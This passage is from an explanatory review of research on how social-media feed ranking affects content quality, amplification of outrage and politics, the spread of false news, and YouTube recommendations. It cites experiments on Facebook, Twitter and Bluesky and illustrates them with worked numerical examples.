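| Small publisher, budget 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Large publisher, budget 17 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Large publisher, tricks cost 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Random recommendations | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tricks are the cheapest way to raise the score, but a publisher that uses more of them must also add enough quality to keep readers from leaving. The large publisher therefore has more of both. When the price of tricks doubles, it uses fewer and needs less quality to make up for them, so quality falls from 4 to 3. If the feed chose articles at random, publishers would gain nothing by spending money on either, and readers would get the plain article, with its value of 1. That is worse for readers than a well-made article without tricks, but better than what they get from the competition for engagement.

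Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in their more general model, the average quality of what people consume can fall as tricks become harder for creators to use, and engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. They also find that a platform ranking by quality would get more engagement than one ranking by engagement, because creators would respond by making better content. But platforms can't observe quality directly, so ranking by quality is more a benchmark than a practical option.

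The two models lead to different advice. If the problem comes from a fixed stock of news and an unusually active minority, a platform can reduce it by giving likes and shares less weight. But if creators respond to whatever the platform rewards, a rule that seems certain to help, such as making clickbait harder to produce, may lower quality. The Twitter data support only the correlation between quality and tricks, not the claims that engagement ranking has lowered the quality of what people post or that any real feed does worse than chance.

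### Ranking as a selection environment

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (November 2026), Clementson argues that researchers have concentrated too much on whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. He describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages. People who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone, including people whose own opinions never changed.

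A simple calculation shows how such a process could build up. Suppose that a fifth of the posts on a service are provocative, that a provocative post reaches twice as many people as a calm one, and that authors copy what gets views, so provocative posts' share of posts each month equals their share of views the month before. Provocative posts get a third of the views in the first month, so they make up a third of the posts in the second. Their share of posts rises to a half in the third month, two thirds in the fourth and four fifths in the fifth. If a provocative post reached only 10 per cent more people than a calm one, the share would still pass a half after about fifteen months.

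Real authors would respond less mechanically, since many have convictions or professional standards. Provocative posts would also start to compete with one another for the same attention. The mix of posts can change even if no author learns to be more provocative, because authors who were always provocative may gain followers while calmer ones give up.

Clementson uses the idea to make sense of experiments that seem to conflict. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months around the 2020 American election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that X's ranked feed did shift some opinions. Neither result is much evidence about how ranking affects what people post. When researchers give some users a chronological feed, authors keep writing for the ranked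 feeds that everyone else has, and both groups read from the same stock of posts. An experiment can therefore find no effect on readers even if ranking has a large effect on what gets posted.

The claim that rewarding engagement changes what gets produced is hard to test, and the direct evidence for it is thin. A good test would follow the same accounts before and after a ranking change and compare them with similar accounts on a service that changed nothing. It would also have to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the audience. Authors on a chronological feed can see likes and shares too, and newspapers had learned that alarming headlines sell copies long before ranked feeds existed.

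Two findings bear indirectly on whether rewarding engagement changes what people produce. In a 2022 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones. This shows that a feed's content can affect what its readers post, but they were responding to what they saw, not to how far their own posts spread. Research on Facebook by Braghieri and colleagues, cited by Germano and colleagues, found that politically extreme articles are about four times as likely as others to get at least 100 shares, and that the most shared articles are more extreme as a group than the articles outlets publish. Extreme articles are clearly rewarded with more shares, but if outlets simply produced whatever people shared most, the articles they publish would look more like the ones that spread, so any adaptation has been incomplete.

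### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The most closely studied change in what a feed rewards came in January 2018, when Facebook began to rank its News Feed by what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful interactions with one another. The company presented the change as putting friends and family first.

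It also affected publishers. Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, said that news people shared and discussed would get "some sort of tailwind", while news they only read would reach fewer people. Publishers therefore knew from the start that sharing and discussion would bring them readers.

More detail came out in 2021, when the press obtained internal Facebook documents. Salem recounts that the *Wall Street Journal* described a points system in which reshares and certain reactions counted for more than likes. He says this matters because a reshare can carry a post to a new audience, while a like only records a reaction. People may also reshare an inflammatory post to condemn it.

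One of the leaked documents, quoted by Germano and colleagues, describes how the system ranked posts from newspapers and politicians. MSI was meant to increase interaction between friends, so the chance that a user would like a *New York Times* article or a post by Donald Trump did not raise its ranking. The ranking of such posts depended on what the company called downstream MSI. A model predicted whether the user would reshare the post and how many likes, comments and further reshares would follow among the user's friends, and the feed ranked the post higher when those predictions were higher.

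Suppose two newspaper articles each reach 1,000 people. The first gets 200 likes and no reshares. The second gets 30 likes and 40 reshares, and each reshare draws five comments or reactions from friends. A feed that ranked by likes would put the first article far ahead, but one that gave a point for each comment or reaction on a reshare would score the second article 200 and the first zero. Under that scoring, a newspaper that wanted to reach people on Facebook had a reason to publish articles like the second, whether the friends' comments were friendly or furious.

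The update also reduced the weight of content and reactions from people who were not friends, multiplying it by between 0.3 and 0.5. Germano and colleagues treat this as an increase in personalisation, which raises polarisation further in their model.

The documents are good evidence of how the score worked, but they are more open to interpretation on the company's motives. Germano and colleagues cite press reports, based on internal material, that Facebook made the change to increase engagement. This is a less lofty aim than the one Zuckerberg announced, but Facebook could have had both. The harm that followed is largely inferred. Whistleblowers linked the update to misinformation and polarisation, but Salem points out that the leaked files don't prove that algorithms alone cause polarisation, or that every reshare does harm.

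Companies have responded to such criticism by saying that their algorithms are politically neutral. Germano and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, who argued this in 2021, and their model is partly a response to him. Its ranking rule treats both sides identically and ignores an item's content, yet it still pushes readers towards the extremes because the people who share most are not typical. Neutral design is therefore a weak defence, although the model can't show that Facebook's update had this effect.

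Germano and colleagues used opinion surveys to look for one. They treated the update as a large increase in η and compared people likely to have been affected by it with people less likely to have been, before and after January 2018. If the two groups' opinions had moved in parallel before the update and diverged afterwards, the update might explain the difference.

The Italian data come from 26,558 interviews between June 2017 and June 2018. The survey had no question about Facebook, so the researchers compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. Before the update, 36 per cent of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, the share rose 4.6 percentage points more among internet users than among the rest. Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other, also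 rose 0.067 points more among internet users, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57. That is about 0.12 standard deviations, although the figure in the paper's text is 0.9.

The two Italian groups showed no sign of diverging before the update. But the difference became statistically significant only from the third month after it, and Italy's general election in March 2018 may have contributed. The result holds without the interviews from January to March, but the election could have kept affecting people after the vote, and it may have affected those who followed it online differently from those who followed it on television.

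The American data, 11,234 responses from six surveys between January 2016 and July 2019, allow a more direct comparison between Facebook users and users of other social media. Before the update, 19 per cent of respondents called themselves very liberal or very conservative. This share then rose 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points more among Facebook users than among the others, depending on what the analysis controls for. The lowest estimate is not statistically significant at the usual thresholds, and the surveys were too irregular to show clearly whether the share had been changing at the same rate in both groups before the update.

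Both sets of results fit the model's prediction about polarisation. Unlike the experiments, they concern a change that reached all of Facebook's users at once, so they could include effects that work through supply. Those effects can't be isolated, because the surveys recorded neither what people saw on Facebook nor what publishers wrote for it. The results also don't test the model's prediction about misinformation, because the surveys measured people's political positions and feelings, not whether their beliefs were true.

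## What amplification means and how it is measured

Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system gives to some content, relative to a named baseline. To measure it, researchers pick a category of content, such as angry posts about politics, and compare how much of it people see in the ranked feed with how much they would see under some alternative. They can report the result as a ratio or as a difference:

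ratio: (exposure in the ranked feed ÷ exposure under the baseline) − 1

difference: exposure in the ranked feed − exposure under the baseline

In both cases a positive number means that the ranking increases exposure, and a negative number means that it reduces it.

For rare content, a ratio can make a small change look large. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on Bluesky, a social network that resembles X. The pilot compared the most-liked posts from one week in May 2024 with a sample of all posts from that week. A classifier rated 4.3 per cent of the most-liked posts as toxic, against 2.9 per cent of the sample. That is an increase of 49 per cent, or 1.4 percentage points. Someone reading 250 posts would see about eleven toxic ones instead of seven.

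### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts in a user's ranked feed are angry posts about politics. The table uses invented numbers to compare this feed with four alternatives.

| Baseline | Angry posts per 100 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of the accounts she follows | 16 | +25% | +4 |
| Random sample of all posts on the platform | 8 | +150% | +12 |
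| The same ranking without personalisation | 25 | −20% | −5 |
| Posts she says she wants to see | 10 | +100% | +10 |

A critic could truthfully say that the feed shows this user two and a half times as much anger as people post. The company could also truthfully reply that personalisation reduces the anger she sees, because the posts most popular with everyone are angrier than the ones the feed picks for her.

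What a study of amplification measures depends on what it compares the user's feed with. A chronological feed shows the effect of ranking beyond her own choice of accounts, while a random sample of posts shows how far her feed misrepresents what people on the platform are posting. Comparison with an unpersonalised feed shows the effect of tailoring the feed to her, and comparison with her stated preferences shows whether she gets more anger than she would choose.

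No baseline for measuring amplification is neutral. Chronological feeds and random samples of posts both give the most space to whoever posts most often. In his replies to the journal's referees, Brady distinguishes a feed that represents a platform's posts from one that represents its users. Suppose 99 people each write one calm post a day and one person writes 50 angry ones. The angry person is 1 per cent of the users but writes about a third of the posts. A feed in which 10 per cent of posts are angry would contain far less anger than a random sample of posts, but ten times as much as a feed that gave every user equal space.

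### Four ways to measure it

A company can run an A/B test of different rankings on its own service. The feeds are real, the samples can be very large, and random assignment rules out the possibility that angrier people chose one of the rankings. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and the company decides which results to publish.

Outsiders often use browser extensions to record what a service shows volunteers. Some extensions also rearrange the feed. Stanford (2025) describes a tool that moved hostile political posts lower in the X feeds of about 1,200 people without the company's cooperation. Extensions capture what real people see, but usually only on a computer and not in a phone app, and the people willing to install one may not be typical users. An extension that only records a feed can't show what the user would have seen otherwise, so researchers need another source for that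 baseline.

Researchers can study feeds without volunteers by using automated test accounts, sometimes called sock puppets. They can set up two groups of accounts that follow the same people, program one group to click on angry posts, and compare their feeds. This method works well for testing how a system responds to a particular behaviour, but it can't establish what a typical user sees because it doesn't measure how many people behave that way.

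Researchers can also write their own ranking algorithms and ask people to use them, which Bluesky allows. They then know exactly how each feed ranks posts and can change one rule at a time. However, a company's algorithm may behave differently from theirs.

### Twitter's own experiment

An early measurement of amplification came from inside Twitter. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users worldwide on a chronological one. By 2020 this control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4 per cent of the other accounts.

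The researchers, who included Twitter staff, measured how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. An amplification of 0 per cent means people with ranked and chronological timelines were equally likely to see at least one of the tweets, and 100 per cent means people with ranked timelines were twice as likely.

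They applied this measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. All the major parties had positive amplification, in some cases above 200 per cent. In six of the countries, the largest mainstream party of the right had significantly more amplification than the largest mainstream party of the left, while in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals had 43 per cent and the Conservatives 167 per cent. In the United Kingdom, Labour had 112 per cent and the Conservatives 176 per cent. Leaving out senior members of the government made little difference to the results.

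Ranked timelines lead to longer visits, which give people more chances to see any politician. This may explain part of the increase that all parties shared, so comparing parties is more informative than looking at the size of any single figure.

When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification separately for each politician, however, they found no significant link with party. Some politicians had amplification of about 400 per cent, while others reached fewer people on ranked timelines than on chronological ones. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose, for example, that two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 people on chronological timelines and 20 on ranked ones, so each has an amplification of 100 per cent.

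| | Party L | Party R |
|---|---|---|
| People reached on chronological timelines | 20 (no overlap) | 10 (same people) |
| People reached on ranked timelines | 30 (10 see both politicians) | 30 (10 see both politicians) |
| Amplification of the party | 50% | 200% |

The ranking treats all four politicians alike, yet party R's amplification is four times party L's. The finding that Twitter amplified the right therefore concerns how many people each party reached as a group. It doesn't show that an individual conservative gained more from the ranking than an individual liberal, or that the system responded to anyone's politics. Huszár and colleagues did not identify the cause.

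They also tested the common belief that ranking favours the political extremes. In countries where far-left or far-right parties held a substantial number of seats, those parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones. The results for news were more mixed. The researchers took more than 100 million tweets linking to articles and sorted the outlets by political slant, using ratings from two organisations, AllSides and Ad Fontes. Under the AllSides ratings, partisan outlets were amplified more than centrist ones, and the partisan right had slightly more amplification than the partisan left, which had 12 per cent. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, the left had 10.5 per cent and the other categories differed little, although neutral outlets still had significantly less than the rest.

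The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking, because the control group was never fully isolated. If ranking leads more people to see and share a politician's tweet, some of their followers in the control group will see it too, which narrows the gap between the groups. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment changed over the years, partly in response to the experiment.

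### An audit through users' browsers

Huszár and colleagues classified tweets by who wrote them or which outlet they linked to. Mainstream and fringe politicians can both write furious or dull tweets, so these results don't show whether ranking favours hostility. Milli and colleagues tested this from outside Twitter in February 2023, with 806 American users recruited through an online research platform.

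Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline, while an overlay hid the tweets until the survey. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to fetch the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets, about twenty in total, in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side.

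The study reports differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings in the chronological timeline varied. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked tweet scored higher for anger than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones.

| Ranked timeline compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
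| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Partisanship and hostility towards the opposing political group (out-group animosity) were both 0.24 standard deviations higher in the ranked timeline. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the opposing group (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). They also reported feeling happier (+0.12), but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. The researchers had expected readers to be happier and less angry, since Twitter tested its rankings partly by whether people came back.

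These results are fairly robust. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and they found a similar pattern when they used the language model GPT-4 to label the tweets in place of the participants. A separate audit by Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets than a chronological timeline would. However, the original study's participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated every tweet, when they would normally have scrolled past many. And a rating given straight after reading a tweet doesn't show that the feeling lasted.

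Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build an alternative timeline. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, partisanship and out-group animosity than Twitter's ranking, and its tweets left readers happier.

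The new timeline was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It also showed readers less hostility toward their own side, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the new timeline and Twitter's own ranking.

When the researchers changed the rule slightly, breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side. Both versions of the rule could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which came from Twitter's ranking. A real platform would have many more to choose from, possibly including civil posts by opponents that users would welcome.

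### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues wrote the feed rankings themselves. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned them to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 US presidential election. *Nature* accepted the research plan before the results were known, which makes it harder to report only the favourable outcomes.

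The control feed showed the newest posts first. The engagement feed started with the posts that had drawn the most interaction across Bluesky over the past day and week, then favoured those that resembled posts the participant had interacted with before. The researchers called the third feed "diversified extremity". It began with the engagement ranking and adjusted the order of political posts in three ways:

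- It lowered posts by "super-posters", people who post more than five times in 24 hours.
- It lowered posts that a classifier judged likely to be toxic.
- It raised posts that a classifier judged likely to be constructive, meaning specific or well-reasoned without being disrespectful.

The engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content most. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that it increased them by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, relative to the chronological feed. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Kellogg Insight at the same university's business school, gives 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election, so the higher figure may apply only to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological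 feed had the same share, a 37 per cent increase would mean that about a third of posts in the engagement feed were political.

The baseline here differs from the one in the Twitter audit. The chronological feed closely matched the mix of posts on Bluesky as a whole, so comparing against it is close to comparing against a random sample of the platform. Some of the extra political content in the engagement feed may therefore reflect participants' own interests, since that feed used their past behaviour to choose posts.

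Weekly surveys showed that the engagement feed made people think their network was more hostile to the other party than the chronological feed did, especially after the election. People with the engagement feed also misjudged what others thought of toxic political posts, but the two university articles disagree about the direction. Northwestern reports that they underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated how acceptable others found them. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with both articles calling the result surprising, because seeing more toxic posts would be expected to make toxicity seem more normal. Brady suggests the result occurred because people also saw others objecting to those posts.

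The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants themselves posted, liked or shared. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds, because participants rarely interacted with the kinds of content the researchers were tracking. Brady calculates in his replies to the referees that, for most kinds of content, the data rule out falls in interaction larger than about 50 to 70 per cent and rises larger than about 100 to 175 per cent. The study could therefore have missed a substantial effect, such as a 50 per cent increase.

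The diversified feed showed people less content that was toxic, political or morally charged than the engagement feed did, both before and after the election. After the election, people who used it also reported enjoying Bluesky more. They logged in about as often as the other groups, but everyone had instructions to log in twice a day, so this is weak evidence on whether a company would lose visitors by adopting the feed.

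The diversified feed's scoring formula, given in the study's supplement, penalises political posts for toxicity. This contradicts Kellogg Insight's description of the feed as reducing the influence of extreme users without making any decision about content. The penalty also means that some of the fall in toxicity follows directly from the design, as one referee pointed out. The effects on enjoyment and perceptions are more informative, because the formula did not guarantee them.

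Although the diversified feed gave extra points to constructive posts, it showed fewer of them than the engagement feed. Brady offers two reasons. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, for instance by condemning a policy while proposing a better one, and the engagement feed favoured these. Super-posters wrote more constructive posts than other users, as well as more toxic ones, so ranking their posts lower removed some of both from the feed.

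Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks is a short time for habits to change. The researchers also excluded 359 people who missed more than three weekly surveys and 166 who used the platform in fewer than five of the eight weeks, although looser rules led to the same conclusions. The experiment is strong evidence that this type of ranking amplifies outrage and politics, but it can't show how much Facebook or TikTok amplifies them, because those platforms' algorithms combine many other signals.

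### When users follow angry accounts

Some of the anger in a feed can come from the accounts a user follows rather than from ranking. Suppose that 10 per cent of all posts on a platform are angry, but 40 per cent of posts from the accounts a user follows are. If 40 per cent of the posts in her ranked feed are also angry, she sees four times the platform's average entirely because of the accounts she follows. If 60 per cent are angry, the ranking has amplified anger by 50 per cent relative to a chronological feed. The share of angry posts in her feed is then 50 percentage points above the platform's average, with 30 points coming from the accounts she follows and 20 from the ranking.

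A defender of the ranking can argue that the extra 20 points are her choice too. She may like the angriest posts best but have no way to ask for them, because following an account means getting everything it posts. Milli and colleagues raise this objection, which is why they asked people about individual tweets. Users gave low ratings to the political tweets that the ranking selected, which is evidence against this defence for political content. Some users may well want what they got, but an average can't show how many.

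In their study of values on X, Epstein and colleagues also separated ranking from following by examining which posts from followed accounts reached the ranked feed. Posts expressing tradition or obedience to rules were more likely to reach it, and those expressing caring or dependability were less likely. The mismatch between users' values and those the ranking favoured (a correlation of −0.15 across all users) is further evidence, though about values rather than anger, that ranking can pull a feed away from what people chose to follow.

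Over time, ranking also influences whom people follow, because they tend to follow accounts they come across in their feeds. Suppose the user in the example found some of her angry accounts through the ranked feed, and that without it she would have followed accounts whose posts were 30 per cent angry. Ranking then also accounts for 10 of the 30 points that seemed to come from her own choices, which brings its total effect to 30 points instead of 20. A comparison with her current chronological feed would miss those 10 points, along with any anger that authors have added to their posts because ranking rewards it.

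## Whether ranking favours false and extreme content

People who say that feeds spread lies may mean that users share false stories more than true ones, that ranking systems show false stories to more people, or that recommendations gradually lead viewers towards extremism. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, users could share many false stories on a service that doesn't rank posts, and a video site could host plenty of extreme material that viewers find only by searching.

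### Do people share false stories more?

The best-known evidence on sharing comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 "cascades" on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original tweet plus the unbroken chain of retweets that follows from it, so a story that ten people tweet independently produces ten cascades. About 3 million people tweeted or retweeted the stories. Six fact-checking organisations judged which stories were true, and they agreed with one another in 95 to 98 per cent of cases.

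False cascades grew larger and faster than true ones. The top 1 per cent of false cascades commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. A true story took about six times as long as a false one to reach 1,500 people. These figures count people who retweeted a story, not people who saw it. False political stories spread furthest.

People who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less than those who spread true ones, so prominent accounts can't explain why false stories spread more. After adjusting for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories about equally, and removing them left the main results unchanged.

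The researchers' preferred explanation is novelty. They compared the stories with a sample of tweets that about 5,000 users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days, and the false stories differed more from those tweets than the true ones did. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The researchers acknowledge that these findings don't prove that novelty causes retweets.

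Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, so three students checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The pattern was nearly identical.

A more serious limit is that the results concern cascades, not stories. A larger fraction of true stories than of false ones had over 1,000 separate cascades. Suppose 2,000 people tweet a true story independently and each gets 10 retweets, while 20 people tweet a false story and each gets 500. The false cascades are 50 times larger, but the true story gets 20,000 retweets and the false one 10,000. An earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours, by Friggeri and colleagues, found more shares per rumour for true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues reply that this study was smaller and predated the rise of false news after 2013. Their own data show that a typical false tweet spread further than a typical true one, but not that people share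 more falsehood than truth.

### Different paths or a more infectious story?

False cascades also had longer chains of retweets and more people at each step. Large cascades tend to have both features whatever they contain, so in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size to test whether false stories travel in a distinctive way. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared.

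A simplified model shows why. Suppose each person who shares a story prompts R others to share it, on average. If R is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) people. A true story with R = 0.5 therefore reaches an average of two sharers. A false story that prompts 70 per cent more shares at each step has R = 0.85 and reaches an average of 6.7. Because this advantage compounds, the false story has about 200 times (1.7¹⁰) as many expected sharers ten steps from the original tweet.

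A cascade of exactly three people can take two shapes. In a fork, the first person prompts both of the others, and in a chain, the first prompts the second, who prompts the third. If the number of people each sharer prompts follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the chain is twice as likely as the fork for every value of R. Cascades of the same size therefore have the same mix of shapes, however infectious the story is. Juul makes the same argument for two standard models of epidemics in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*

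If falsehoods travelled through unusually long chains, a platform could slow them by putting warnings on stories that had been reshared many times in succession. Ugander argues in Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) that such a rule would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that lower infectiousness, such as asking people to consider a story's accuracy before they share it. The article's claim that false news didn't spread more broadly or deeply than real news is too strong. It is true only when comparing cascades of equal size, and Juul still concludes in the slides that false news spreads further overall.

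The shapes of the cascades are partly guesswork. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains that Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who passed a story to whom, and larger cascades leave more room for error. The number of people in a cascade doesn't depend on that inference, so the finding about size is more secure than any finding about depth.

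Very little of this is about ranking. Twitter showed tweets in chronological order until 2016, so for most of the period people were spreading false stories without a ranking system promoting them.

### Does ranking promote false stories?

Posts that people are more likely to share may score only slightly higher in a system trained to predict engagement. Post A in the earlier worked example scored 0.1275 under Twitter's 2023 weights. Raising its repost probability by 70 per cent brings the score to 0.1345, an increase of about 5 per cent. A false story would gain much more if it also provoked replies, but data on retweets don't show whether false stories do.

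High engagement on a ranked feed is also ambiguous because the ranking affects how many people see a post. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites research by Edelson and colleagues showing that sources of misinformation on Facebook get unusually high engagement for their number of followers. Their readers may be keener, or Facebook may have shown their posts to more people. The engagement figures alone fit both explanations.

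View counts show more directly what ranking favours. Corsi (2023), in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, collected about 2.7 million tweets on Covid-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023, soon after Twitter began to release view counts. He compared tweets linking to sites that raters had scored low for reliability with tweets linking to reliable sites. To ensure he was comparing similar tweets, he sorted them into 16 groups by the author's follower count and the tweet's engagement.

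Tweets about Covid-19 that linked to untrustworthy sources got 19.2 per cent more views, and those about climate change got 95.8 per cent more. Most of the difference came from the group with the highest engagement and the most followers. Corsi repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data. Tweets linking to untrustworthy sources got more views in 98 per cent of the resamples for climate change but only 84 per cent for Covid-19, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

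A deeper problem with the method is that engagement depends on views, so matching tweets by engagement can create a difference in views that ranking did not cause. Suppose a reliable tweet and an unreliable tweet each get 100 likes, but one in 50 viewers likes the reliable tweet and only one in 100 likes the unreliable one. The reliable tweet then has 5,000 views and the unreliable one has 10,000. A study that matched the two would report an amplification of 100 per cent, although the difference arose because a smaller share of viewers liked the unreliable tweet. The view counts also include people who saw a tweet outside the ranked timeline.

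An experiment later that year avoided these problems by controlling what people saw. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, had 243 users install a browser extension that limited their X homepage to the ranked timeline for one week and the chronological timeline for another week, in random order. News links made up 3.26 per cent of the tweets they saw in the chronological week and 0.94 per cent in the ranked week. People loaded about 700 more tweets in the ranked week but saw about 30 fewer with news links.

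The outlets in the ranked week were less extreme and less closely aligned with users' own politics, although the researchers had predicted that ranking would favour extreme, unreliable and politically agreeable outlets. In the abstract, the researchers also describe the outlets in the ranked week as slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Even if ranking leaves the average reliability of news links unchanged, it can reduce exposure to bad ones by showing fewer links of any kind. If a tenth of all news links led to untrustworthy sources, 1,000 tweets would contain about three such links in the chronological week and one in the ranked week. But Corsi judged tweets by the sites they linked to, as did Wang and colleagues, so neither study counts false claims typed into a tweet or posted as a screenshot. X's ranking holds back links, so false claims without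 links may make up a larger share of what it promotes.

The two studies' findings are compatible. Corsi examined which tweets with links got the most views, while Wang and colleagues examined the mix of news people saw, and X changed its system between the two studies. Together they give weak evidence that Twitter favoured untrustworthy links in early 2023, and better evidence that by the end of that year ranked timelines contained no more of these links than chronological ones.

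### Taking away reshares

Resharing is one of the main ways stories spread on Facebook. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting American users to a feed without reshared posts for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports that untrustworthy content fell by nearly a third and that very few of the people invited took part.

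The users without reshares also clicked and reacted less, and they knew less about the news. Removing reshares evidently took away accurate reporting as well as unreliable content. The researchers are less sure that the loss of knowledge would hold for all Facebook users, since their volunteers may not have been typical. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

This experiment is good evidence that resharing increases exposure to untrustworthy sources, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Facebook's system still ranked the remaining posts, so the experiment compared two ranked feeds. A platform could remove reshares to reduce false stories in its feed, but it should expect some users to become less informed.

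### Why a chronological feed can be worse

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a companion experiment by the same researchers, moved people on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed, who then saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed removed engagement ranking, but it also removed Facebook's penalty on posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so the result doesn't prove that ranking by engagement reduces misinformation.

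The following table uses invented numbers to separate the two effects.

| Feed | Posts from untrustworthy sources, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Chronological | 5 |
| Ranked by predicted engagement only | 10 |
| Ranked by predicted engagement, with untrustworthy sources demoted | 3 |

In this example, ranking by predicted engagement doubles the number of untrustworthy posts from 5 to 10, and the demotion then removes 70 per cent of them. An experiment comparing the platform's real feed with a chronological one would find that ranking cut such posts from 5 to 3. The company could truthfully report this, but a critic would still be right that optimising for engagement favours untrustworthy sources. To measure the effect of that optimisation alone, the company would have to show some users a feed with its protections switched off.

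Trends in engagement with false-news sites suggest that a platform's protections can have large effects. In *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu (2018) followed 570 sites known for producing false stories from January 2015 to July 2018. Interactions with these sites rose on both Facebook and Twitter until the end of 2016, then fell sharply on Facebook while continuing to rise on Twitter. The ratio of Facebook engagements to Twitter shares dropped by about 60 per cent.

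Other news, business and culture sites showed no similar pattern, so a general decline in Facebook's traffic to publishers is an unlikely explanation. Some producers of false stories may have moved to new web addresses not on the list, but this would have lowered the figures for both platforms. The timing fits the measures Facebook took after the 2016 election, although the data can't show which worked or how much of the fall came from ranking.

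### The YouTube rabbit hole

In the version of the extremism claim that became popular in the late 2010s, someone watches a mainstream political video on YouTube, the site recommends something a little more extreme, and after enough clicks the viewer is watching white nationalists. Critics called this the rabbit hole.

An influential early study by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) tracked people through their public comments on YouTube and found that many who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones. The researchers also collected YouTube's recommendations and found that some routes led from the milder channels towards the more extreme. But comments don't show how a person arrived at a video, and perhaps hardly anyone took those routes. The researchers also collected the recommendations without personalisation, so they couldn't tell what any particular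 viewer saw.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, which it calls "borderline" content, or that spread harmful misinformation, such as fake cures. Viewers could still search for these videos or subscribe to the channels that made them. A study that finds no rabbit hole after this change is therefore weak evidence about what YouTube's recommendations did before it.

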